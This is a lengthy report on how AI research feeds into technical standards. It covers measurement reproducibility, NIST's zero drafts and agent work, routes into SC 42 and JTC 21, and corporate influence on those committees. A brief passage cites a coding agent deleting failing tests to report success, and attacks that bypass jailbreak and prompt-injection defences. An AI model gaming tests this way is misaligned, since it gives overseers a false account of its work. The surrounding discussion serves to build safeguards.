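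Suppose the standard sets a pass mark of 5%. A chatbot whose average score across all laboratories would be 8% has about a one in six chance of passing at a laboratory picked at random. A developer could also look for a lenient laboratory. A cautious regulator might require a score low enough to give 95% confidence that the chatbot's average is below 5%. That score would have to be at least 5.2 points (1.645 × 3.16) below the pass mark, which would make it negative. If the spread is the same at every level, even a perfect score of zero would not be enough, so the regulator could not use this pass mark.

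Running the test more often in each laboratory barely improves agreement between laboratories. If each laboratory averages ten runs, the within-laboratory variance falls from 1 to 0.1, but the between-laboratory variance stays at 9, so two laboratories could still differ by about 8.4 points. A better approach is to find out why they differ, perhaps by giving them all the same rules for judging answers. If that brought the between-laboratory standard deviation down to 1 point, two laboratories could differ by about 4 points, even with only one run each.

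Researchers have to run an interlaboratory study to estimate these numbers. They might ask eight laboratories to test the same model version five times each. The variance within each laboratory gives σ<sub>r</sub>². The variance of the eight laboratory averages gives σ<sub>L</sub>² plus one-fifth of σ<sub>r</sub>², so subtracting one-fifth of σ<sub>r</sub>² leaves σ<sub>L</sub>². Machine learning papers often report error bars over random seeds, but these usually cover only variation within one laboratory. In this example, they would show less than a third of the real spread.

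### From a finding to a clause

Tamponi and colleagues describe a study whose authors trained a neural network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They then tested it on other images from the same hospital and on an American dataset. Suppose the network had done clearly worse on the American images. A first draft of a clause might read, "The system shall be robust to changes in patient population," but an auditor could not check it.

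The first step is to choose which measure of performance must stay stable. The study used AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates diseased from healthy cases across all possible cut-offs. A clinic uses only one cut-off, and the main harm is a missed patient. The clause should therefore use sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system detects, at the cut-off the company recommends. It should also use specificity, the share of healthy patients the system correctly clears, because otherwise the company could achieve high sensitivity by flagging almost everyone.

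The next step is to define the disturbance. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, but the American ones showed features associated with it, alongside other lung abnormalities. A drop in performance could therefore come from a difference in the population or in what counted as "positive". Researchers can discuss both explanations in a paper, but a clause must specify one disturbance, so here it would require confirmed cases at both sites.

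The drafter can then fit the text into the sentence pattern that Schnitzer and colleagues take from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, a standard on how engineers write requirements:

| Part of the sentence | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Condition | Where a provider intends the system for use at sites that did not supply training data, |
| Subject | the provider |
| Verb | shall |
| Action | measure its sensitivity and specificity at the recommended cut-off |
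| Constraint | on images of at least 500 confirmed cases and 500 confirmed non-cases from one such site. |

The choice of 500 cases also needs to be justified. If sensitivity is about 90%, 500 cases give a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A second clause would require the company to report how much the results differ from those at the training hospital, with confidence intervals. An informative note could explain that performance can fall when scanners or patients differ. Annex ZA would link both clauses to the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) of the Act and state that they only partly cover it.

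An auditor can check this version, but it loses a good deal. The study's AUROC figures no longer support the clause directly, so somebody has to reanalyse the data for sensitivity. The clause now requires testing at only one outside hospital, and a company can pick one that resembles its training site. The clause also sets no limit on the drop, so a system that loses 20 points of sensitivity complies as long as the company measures and reports the loss.

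It doesn't transfer well to other products either. Tamponi and colleagues compare the tuberculosis system with a similar network that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths, because tampering was the more plausible threat. A clause general enough for both systems would again be close to the first attempt. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), who break the Act's requirements down into checks for assessors, find that such detailed mappings are still limited.

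The JRC wants a few requirements that apply across sectors, with more specific ones where necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that such requirements can be both general and precise. They propose adding domain-specific standards and a repository of recommended methods that companies can help update. The repository could keep up with research better than a standard can. But its newest methods would only be informative, so a company that used them would get useful advice without a presumption of conformity.

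### Reproducibility as stability

Because many AI systems give different outputs to the same input, Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". A laboratory would first fix the random seeds and software versions and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use and measure how much the results change. Standards could require confidence intervals for safety metrics and a report of the variation across runs and hardware. Companies could supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders can rerun the tests. The general standard would leave performance thresholds to sector-specific documents.

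The basic idea is sound and has precedent. Chemists don't expect two laboratories to report identical lead levels either, and ISO 5725 exists because results vary. A committee could adopt this definition without a new theory of measurement for AI.

However, the packaged test environment can lead laboratories to agree on a wrong result. In the chatbot example, laboratories differed by 3 points because they wrote different prompts and judged answers differently. If they all run the developer's package, with its prompts and automatic judge, most of that difference disappears, and they may agree to within half a point. But if the judge misses half of the dangerous answers, every laboratory will report about half the true rate. ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, meaning how closely results agree, from trueness, meaning how close their average is to the correct value. The package improves precision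 but can hide poor trueness. Running it is a good way to check that a developer reported its own test honestly, but a poor substitute for an independent test.

A stable average can also hide unstable behaviour. A triage system might miss 5% of urgent cases in every run but miss different patients each time, so the outcome for a given patient depends on chance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, so the standard would have to specify which properties must be stable, and whether they must be stable for each case or only on average.

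The definition also needs a limit, because without one no company can fail. If a clause only requires a confidence interval, a company can report a failure rate of "between 0% and 12%" and comply. Bisconti and Galisai would let sector documents set the performance thresholds, but whoever writes those documents will need to know how much of the spread in results comes from the measurement itself. The white paper makes an argument and doesn't report a trial that could measure this. In one useful trial, several laboratories would receive the same model and written clause, and each would build its own test set before anyone saw the developer's package.

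## How can researchers get their work into a standard?

A research group with a well-tested method still needs someone to present it to a committee. Anyone can send comments to NIST, which is turning some of the input it receives into draft standards. SC 42 and JTC 21 take text mainly from experts appointed by national bodies, so a researcher usually has to join an organisation first. NIST is the easier place to start, but text submitted there has to go through more steps before it becomes a standard.

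### NIST's zero drafts

NIST started its zero drafts project in March 2025. NIST says people kept raising concerns that AI standards were arriving too slowly and that too few kinds of expert were helping to write them. Fixing both problems at once is hard because more participants usually bring more disagreements to settle. NIST tries to do so by consulting widely before the formal process begins, when nobody has to vote.

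NIST first proposes a list of topics and asks which to choose and how to limit their scope. For each chosen topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, lists four channels for input in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*: email, listening sessions run by outside organisations, a working group on standards coordination, and NIST's AI consortium. A listening session suits several laboratories that have tested the same method, because they can present their results together and answer questions.

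NIST proposed four topics and chose two, the documentation of AI and TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The other two were a map of terms for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. NIST may return to those if the project continues after the pilot. Researchers can still suggest topics, and NIST wants ones that are clearly bounded, mature enough to standardise and distinct from existing projects. Someone with a promising but little-used watermarking method would struggle to show that it is mature enough.

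### The outline on testing

*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, a July 2025 outline from NIST, describes a general framework for planning evaluations. NIST uses "evaluation" as the broad term and "testing" for evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. For example, the developer of a hospital triage program might verify that it does everything in the written specification, and the hospital might then discover during validation that the specification doesn't cover children.

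The main text would define these terms, explain what each activity requires, and advise organisations on setting objectives, assigning staff and reporting results. NIST plans to put particular methods in an appendix, because it thinks they are changing too fast to prescribe in the main text. The appendix, which NIST calls "necessarily incomplete", would list each method's inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses, including the risk that test questions have leaked into training data.

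A team that has studied measurement itself has a better chance of shaping the standard's main text than a team with a new jailbreak test, which could get an entry in the appendix at most. The main text would define validity, reliability and measurement error and discuss how to sample cases. If eight laboratories have shown that their scores differ mainly because they judge borderline answers differently, that finding could support a clause on reporting how evaluators judge answers. The clause would still be useful after the original prompts were outdated.

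NIST took comments for the first full draft until 12 September 2025. Its project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still linked only to the outline. Soon afterwards NIST released a separate framework, the "TEVV-Athlon", which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for building customised evaluations from a series of events. The framework covers some of the same ground, but it isn't one of the pilot's two zero drafts.

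### The draft on documentation

The documentation project has moved faster. NIST first considered covering whole AI systems, but its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) narrowed the scope to datasets and models. According to Digital Policy Alert, commenters had five weeks to respond to this outline, from 12 September to 17 October 2025.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, objected to the narrower scope. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it asked NIST to at least recognise that documenting systems is important and name it as future work. CDT also wanted more practical advice, such as on how organisations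 should decide what to document.

The full draft came out in July 2026. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) say that documentation of whole systems is less mature and leave it to future work. CDT didn't get the wider scope it wanted, but this is close to its fallback request. The draft also includes practical material that appears to be new, such as advice on keeping the process manageable. However, NIST doesn't say which comments led to which passages, and others may have asked for the same things.

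CDT pointed to the frameworks it had found as evidence, while NIST saw too little literature for a standard to build on. Publishing a framework doesn't show that ordinary companies can use it. Researchers who want system documentation in a later standard could have several organisations fill in the same template for real products, and then report which fields the organisations left blank or understood differently.

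Most of the July draft is advice. It describes what documentation can affect, from staff time to public trust, and what makes a document useful, such as being correct, up to date and easy to find. The requirements are in two templates, one for datasets and one for models, and an assessor could check a company's documents against them. Others can extend the templates with "profiles". The draft applies to public documentation even if the model is not public. It also discusses trade-offs. For example, evaluation results can help a buyer choose a suitable model, but they can also help an attacker find the model's weaknesses.

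The definition of a model matters most for safety. Amironesei and Dunietz define it as only the architecture and the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A company might keep its chatbot from giving instructions for weapons mainly by screening the answers with a separate program. A document that follows the template could describe the model thoroughly and leave out this filter. NIST asked reviewers for a principled way to include some surrounding components without including the whole system. A researcher with a workable way to draw this boundary could have changed the standard's scope by answering.

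Comments closed on 16 September. NIST accepted them in any form but preferred that commenters use its template and suggest replacement wording. It also asked them to disclose any use of AI assistants. All submissions become public, and the final document may acknowledge significant contributions. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that late comments may still inform NIST's contributions to the formal process.

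NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the American mirror committee for SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose the draft as a project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, NIST expects to contribute heavily, but as "just one voice among many". Experts from other countries could rewrite or delete any clause, so a researcher whose idea made it into NIST's draft would still need someone to defend it in the working group.

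The first full draft appeared 16 months after the project began. That time could be worthwhile if the draft shortens SC 42's drafting stage, but nobody can measure the time saved until SC 42 adopts a zero draft. On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news had no entry for a revision of the documentation draft or a submission to INCITS/AI, although the list leaves out some drafts.

### NIST's other calls and its work on agents

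NIST's vocabulary has changed, which affects searches for its current drafts. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now calls itself the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its own page. Its newer documents use "SI" for what researchers and SC 42 still call AI.

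CAISSI's latest call, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system's help than without it. NIST (2026) is also revising its terminology for attacks on AI systems, this time focusing on agents, and intends the revised terminology to inform other standards. An earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers benchmarks for language models and agents.

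| Draft or request | Subject | Comment deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | 22 February 2027 (open) |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Terms for attacks and defences | 18 December 2026 (open) |
| NIST AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon | 6 October 2026 |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Documentation zero draft | 16 September 2026 |
| Concept paper | Identity and authorisation of agents | 2 April 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | 31 March 2026 |
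| Request for information | Security of agents | 9 March 2026 |

In this table, only the documentation draft belongs to the zero drafts pilot. The others are NIST guidance or preparation for it and have no set path to SC 42, but they can still matter. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect NIST's voluntary guidance on agents to become a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases and to be used in federal purchasing and insurance.

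The last few calls include some from the start of NIST's work on agents, AI systems that can act on their own, for example by writing code or managing email. CAISI launched the programme on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promised to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it also invited people to register for listening sessions on particular sectors.

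The request for information on agent security drew more than 80 substantive comments. Companies and trade associations make up most of Wallsten and Lam's list, but groups from Princeton, MIT and Johns Hopkins also replied. Japan's national body for SC 42 replied too, which suggests that NIST's calls are also a way to reach people who work on international standards.

Alignment researchers had an unusually direct opening here. The possible security threats in NIST's request included misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. A researcher who had seen a coding agent delete failing tests to report success could describe this as a threat to software integrity, a term that security standards already use.

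The comments also show how a negative result can support a requirement. Two of the policy organisations that replied cited attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) more than 90% of the time. Several companies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted at least one control outside the model that always enforces the same rule, such as a block on payments above a set amount. A clause requiring such a control could outlast the particular attacks that showed why it was needed. Princeton researchers instead proposed protocols for measuring reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs between 99.9% and 99.999%.

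Since then, NIST has published parts of the work but no agent standard. In February its cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on agent identity (NIST, 2026), asking which existing standards are used by organisations and how to limit prompt injection. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on the subject, followed on 27 October. Wallsten and Lam worry that whichever identity design NIST favours will become the default that every other firm's products must work with. Researchers with evidence against a design should therefore present it while NIST is still comparing the options.

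### Ways into SC 42 and JTC 21

The formal committees have several entrances, with different rights attached.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can contribute | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | People the national body admits, including academics | Comments and a say in the country's vote | Any stage |
| Working group | Experts whom a national body or liaison organisation nominates | Whole clauses, definitions and tests | Working drafts |
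| Liaison organisation | Bodies that the committee accepts as partners | Documents, comments and experts, but no vote | Working and committee drafts |
| European stakeholder organisation | EU-recognised groups for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment | Comments, experts and formal opinions, but no vote | Drafting and enquiry |
| Public comment | Anyone, usually through a national body's website | Objections and replacement wording | Enquiry |
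| Project leader or editor | An expert whom the committee appoints | The combined text and proposed answers to comments | First draft to final text |

Most researchers should start with their country's mirror committee, contacting BSI in Britain or INCITS/AI in the United States. Admission rules and fees vary by country. Once admitted, researchers can ask the national body to nominate them to an international or European working group.

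Under the ISO/IEC rules, working group experts act in a personal capacity, so they can support a test that their own country later opposes. A researcher therefore has to convince the other experts on technical grounds first, and then several mirror committees when countries vote. Collaborators abroad can help. If a Dutch, a German and an Italian laboratory have all tried a method, each can explain it to its own mirror committee, and the working group may receive similar comments from three countries.

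Liaison status is harder to get. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, an organization seeking it with SC 42 must be a nonprofit legal entity with members from around the world or a broad region, and two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it. A single university laboratory wouldn't normally qualify, but an international research association could. Some liaisons cover a whole committee, but an association interested in a single standard needs only a liaison with one working group.

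European stakeholder organisations can also bring research to JTC 21. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for example, follows the AI standards closely. A sociologist who has found that warehouse staff stop questioning an automated scheduler after a few weeks could take the evidence to ETUC, whose experts could use it in comments on human oversight. The sociologist would attend far fewer meetings than an expert in the working group, but would have less control over the final wording.

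Public comment takes the least commitment. Commenters usually fill in a form with the clause, the type of comment, the reason and a proposed change. If a test is unreliable, a good comment would propose a fix, such as having two people judge each borderline answer, and attach results showing how much this reduces disagreement between laboratories. The working group can then accept, adapt or reject a specific sentence, whereas a comment that only calls the test unreliable leaves the group to find a solution. Under the emergency measures for the delayed EU standards, even a good technical comment may have to wait for the next edition.

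Editors have the most continuous influence. They combine contributions into one text, suggest answers to comments and often find compromise wording. They can't insert their own research without the working group's agreement, and countries can object. But an editor who understands a study can stop the group from losing a qualification when it shortens a clause.

### Publishing alongside confidential drafts

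SC 42 and JTC 21 keep working drafts inside the committee. This lets experts try out compromises without defending each one in public, and it protects text that the standards bodies later sell. But this is awkward for academics, who can't post a draft clause online for feedback or cite it in a paper. ISO and European standards also don't normally say who wrote each clause, so an academic may get little credit for a successful contribution.

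The easiest solution is to publish the method before proposing it. A team that has developed a prompt injection test, for example, can release a paper with the procedure, the code and perhaps a suggested clause, then submit the same material through its mirror committee. Other laboratories can try the test while the committee discusses it. The team can keep publishing its own results as long as it doesn't reproduce the committee's text or describe the internal debate. If a new paper would closely follow a current discussion, it is sensible to check with the working group's convenor first.

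Publishing first also helps meet the Commission's demand for methods that practitioners accept, because a committee can't treat a method as generally acknowledged if only its own members have seen it. When the enquiry draft becomes available, outsiders can compare it with the paper and check whether the committee kept the important conditions.

Researchers can write about the standards themselves using public texts. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, needed only the AI Act. The Commission's request, enquiry drafts and NIST's outlines can support similar work, although copyright limits how much of an enquiry draft a paper can reproduce. NIST publishes the comments it receives, so a company or university should not include test questions that it needs to keep secret.

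### Research programmes that feed standards

Pre-normative research supplies the methods and data that a later standard will need. Researchers can do it before a committee has agreed on a project, when there is still time to discover that a method doesn't work.

NIST runs some of this research itself and offers ways for others to take part. It has announced a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation. It has also announced a sequestered testbed, a closed-off environment where researchers can run evaluations. CAISI also signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators of language models should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. A standard on reporting test scores could apply this recommendation to any benchmark a company chose.

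In Europe, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and CEN-CENELEC hold joint workshops called "Putting Science Into Standards". The June 2022 workshop covered data quality for trustworthy AI, and researchers could present their methods there almost a year before the Commission formally requested a standard on datasets. HSbooster.eu paired EU-funded research projects with advisers who could tell them which committees might want their results.

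These programmes would be most useful if they paid for interlaboratory studies. A single research group has little reason to organise one, because repeated corrections to someone else's test make a weak paper.

### The AI Standards Lab, SaferAI and the AI safety institutes

The AI Standards Lab is a nonprofit that turns safety literature into standards language and risk checklists. One of its researchers, Koen Holtman, wrote the guide to European standard-setting with Pouget. The Lab's largest public contribution is *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024), by Gipiškis, San Joaquin, Chin and colleagues. It catalogues what can go wrong when companies develop, train and deploy general-purpose AI, and lists established and experimental ways to manage those risks. They wrote the entries to stand alone and to fit any regulatory system.

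The Lab released the catalogue into the public domain, so committees can copy from it without asking for a licence. An editor who needs a paragraph on poisoned training data can take one from the catalogue and adapt it, whereas a normal research paper would spread the same information over an introduction and several experiments. JTC 21's programme has included a technical report with a checklist for AI risk management, and a catalogue like this would be useful source material for it.

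A checklist can help a company notice a risk it had overlooked, but it rarely gives an auditor a way to judge whether the company has done enough. "Consider whether the model could deceive its evaluators" is a reasonable prompt for a risk assessment, but a requirement to test for deception would need an agreed procedure. The catalogue is therefore more likely to appear in informative text than in a "shall" clause. The catalogue is also about general-purpose AI, which is largely outside the EU's current request.

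It is also hard to show how much of the Lab's text has survived. Readers can compare the catalogue with enquiry drafts, but a shared mention of data poisoning would prove little, because many other documents list it. A distinctive phrase or an unusual combination of measures would be better evidence. Even then, readers might not be able to tell whether the Lab's experts proposed it or somebody else copied it from the paper.

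SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has taken part more directly. Its standards specialist, James Gealy, co-leads prEN 18228, the EU risk management standard, which will shape how companies identify and judge risks under the AI Act. So a small safety organisation can get one of the most important drafting jobs in JTC 21.

The draft's second enquiry also shows the limits of that position, since a project leader may still have to rework carefully prepared wording when national bodies disagree. Comparing the two enquiry drafts offers a rare chance to see which ideas survived the first round of comments, but it wouldn't show which of them came from SaferAI or what the working group had removed before the first enquiry.

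*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that government AI safety institutes have other advantages: they combine technical staff with government standing, and they can bring national experts together. It proposes three tracks for cooperation, one among the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, one that includes both the United States and China, and one that is globally inclusive. The institutes' international network has since published a list of key practices and open questions on AI measurement, which could give national delegations a common starting point.

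CAISI, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, also tests models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. Repeated evaluations can expose unclear test instructions, which CAISI can then correct in its guidance. Academic groups may have equally good ideas but less chance to try them on so many advanced systems.

Some safety results will interest CAISI more than others. NIST's description of the center's work emphasizes demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI must also oppose foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A researcher who wants a demanding test for European hiring systems would probably do better with JTC 21. A method for measuring whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology fits CAISI's uplift draft well, and its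 authors can still submit it before the February deadline.

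## Do companies control the committees?

Researchers who join JTC 21 or SC 42 will work alongside many employees of technology companies, and the largest companies have several advantages over other members. There is less evidence that these companies get the text they want. In the best-documented dispute, over the quality management standard for the AI Act, they lost the main point.

### Who takes part

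CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Even their internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, according to the European Commission. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom colleagues' posts or speaker profiles linked to the committee. It found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
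|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two rows and concludes that business holds 55% of the places. The Commission had told it that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, so at least 57 were missing from the count. If the total was exactly 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the missing experts worked in business) to 68% (if all of them did). Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants mostly don't, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias in who lists their membership online. It couldn't confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one.

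A second count seems to contradict the first. In March 2025 JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which a trade union representative chairs, surveyed the experts. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It gives no response rate, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders can't access. Weeks before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

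Both counts could be roughly right, because the result depends on whether consultants count as corporate. Without consultants, corporations hold only 38% of the places in Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire, even if a large technology company pays for the work. Consultants don't have to declare their clients, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

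The headcount gives less support to the more specific claim that American "Big Tech" dominates. About 13 people worked for US companies, which is nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives and 9% of the whole sample. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, and Huawei was the only Chinese company. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one representative each.

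Corporate Europe Observatory also found that industry held more than half of the places on the French, British and Dutch national mirror committees. Civil society held 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one, while academics held about a fifth on both.

There is no comparable count for SC 42. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find for ISO come from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and nongovernmental organisations 3%. People who attend both committees told the Observatory that SC 42 consists almost entirely of large technology companies. This is only their impression, but it fits public information about the committee's leadership. In January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

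### How well-funded members gain influence

Working groups decide by consensus, so a company can't win just by sending the most people, but it can make its own view look like the consensus. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from another country's delegation. Some sources also said that companies pay consultants to join national bodies where they have no office, though this is harder to verify.

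Preparation also helps. A working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the work, explains that a company can submit its internal policy as a first draft. If the group builds on it, the company will have little to change when the standard comes into force, while its competitors have to start from scratch. Academics can also take advantage of the call for contributions if they arrive with a finished clause.

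Editors and convenors have more continuous influence, and companies can give their employees time for these jobs. In late 2024, more than a third of the planned standards on JTC 21's public project list were highly similar to ISO/IEC documents. The list named editors for seven of those ISO/IEC documents, and six of the editors worked for companies. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their mirror committee has agreed, but one JTC 21 expert said they can still influence a discussion with a well-timed question or half-hearted support.

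The long hours are hardest on participants from outside companies. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A nonprofit expert waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC says that combining her members' feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. Following a subject through SC 42 as well takes roughly twice the time, and the European stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to take part there. The emergency drafting group of October 2025 was to consist of experts already active in JTC 21, which favoured people who had the resources to be active. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates at CEN-CENELEC over participation rules and working methods.

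Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspect that large companies deliberately delay JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO and IEC. None offers proof, and people who disagree in good faith also often have long disputes. Large companies do not hold all the important roles. SaferAI co-leads the risk management standard, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

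### What happened to the text

The quality management dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited it in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. Other experts objected that it covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. After more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and rewrite the rest. The European Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. JTC 21 then produced EN 18286, so the companies failed to get ISO/IEC 42001 adopted unchanged, though some of its wording may survive in the new standard.

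The deepest disagreement was over the word "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation. Under that definition, a company whose hiring tool rejects too many older applicants could weigh the harm to them against the sales it would lose by withdrawing the tool. The AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which don't include lost sales. The expert on both committees said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 looked at it with a law in mind.

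One explanation is that SC 42 had too few members who would notice the problem. Another is that the definition suited its original purpose, helping companies manage themselves, and became a problem only when somebody proposed using it for a law. The same expert blames lobbying for the many ISO/IEC documents that contain recommendations rather than requirements, since requirements cost companies money. That may be true, but countries with very different laws also find it easier to agree on recommendations. Choosing between these explanations would require the earlier drafts and a record of who asked for each change. Corporate Europe Observatory relies on testimony, much of it anonymous, and doesn't show a company weakening a particular clause over other members' objections.

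The claims from the other side are just as hard to check. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that their work in the groups was improving protection of fundamental rights, but the organisation quotes no clause that they changed. Dornier said nobody would know until after the votes whether wider participation had made a difference. EN 18286 has since passed its votes, and its notion of risk is presumably closer to the one that unions and consumer groups wanted. That change can't be credited to them alone, because the Commission had also objected to the notion of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 and could refuse to cite the standard.

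### The case for industry participation

Companies know things about their AI systems that outsiders don't. A hospital software company, for example, knows which records a regulator could realistically demand and which failures turn up only after a year of use. Without that knowledge, JTC 21 might write a logging requirement for data that the systems can't record. Companies also have to apply the finished standard, and the European Commission considers it reasonable for a standard's main users to play a central part in writing it. CEN and CENELEC don't pay their experts, so without company staff the committees would lose many of their drafters.

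The procedure also limits any one company's influence. A company may have people in five delegations, but it still has to persuade the other members of each mirror committee, and the draft then has to get through the public enquiry, the countries' votes and the Commission's assessment.

These limits work well against a single company with an unusual demand. They work less well when most companies want the same thing, such as fewer mandatory tests, because industry holds more than half the seats on the mirror committees for which Corporate Europe Observatory had figures. But companies often disagree. A company that sells testing services gains from mandatory tests, and a European manufacturer may want detailed documentation from the American company whose model it buys.

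Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI for *European AI Standards* and found that startups and smaller firms also feel shut out. According to *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, a company realistically needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and the planned timetable left most companies, especially smaller ones, too little time. This makes early influence more valuable, because a large company whose internal policy became the first draft has already done much of the work that a startup only begins when the standard comes out.

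The study reflects the perspective of the organisations that carried it out, the German AI Association (an industry group) and the General Catalyst Institute (part of a venture capital firm). The interviewees included the language model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, neither of which is a typical small business. Still, complaints about large companies are hard to dismiss as hostility to business when other businesses make them too. Startups and civil society groups don't always want the same remedy, though, since a startup may want fewer requirements and a consumer group may want more.

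### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory called for the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. JTC 21 would then have to publish its experts' affiliations, its minutes and its working documents. Consultants would have to name their clients, and the committee would need a more balanced membership.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September and asked the European Commission 13 questions, including how many experts represent each kind of interest. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official figures. It also rejected the expert group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because it argued that such a requirement would exclude every company that sells AI.

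That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to disclosing them. A committee could let a Microsoft employee take part and still publish the employer's name. The Commission objected to publication for a different reason. It said that CEN and CENELEC sell standards, and somebody would have to assess how openness would affect their business. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had described transparency as part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct. Under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes are not supposed to identify one another without consent. One nonprofit expert understood the confidentiality rules to forbid even saying who was on the committee.

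In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified its supervision and its efforts at inclusion. But the Ombudsman pointed out that the court ruling on access to cited standards had left open whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry team asked to meet Commission officials to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

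The European Ombudsman cleared the Commission in November. She was satisfied that it holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve more civil society groups. Her decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't establish whether companies dominate JTC 21.

### Proposals for reform

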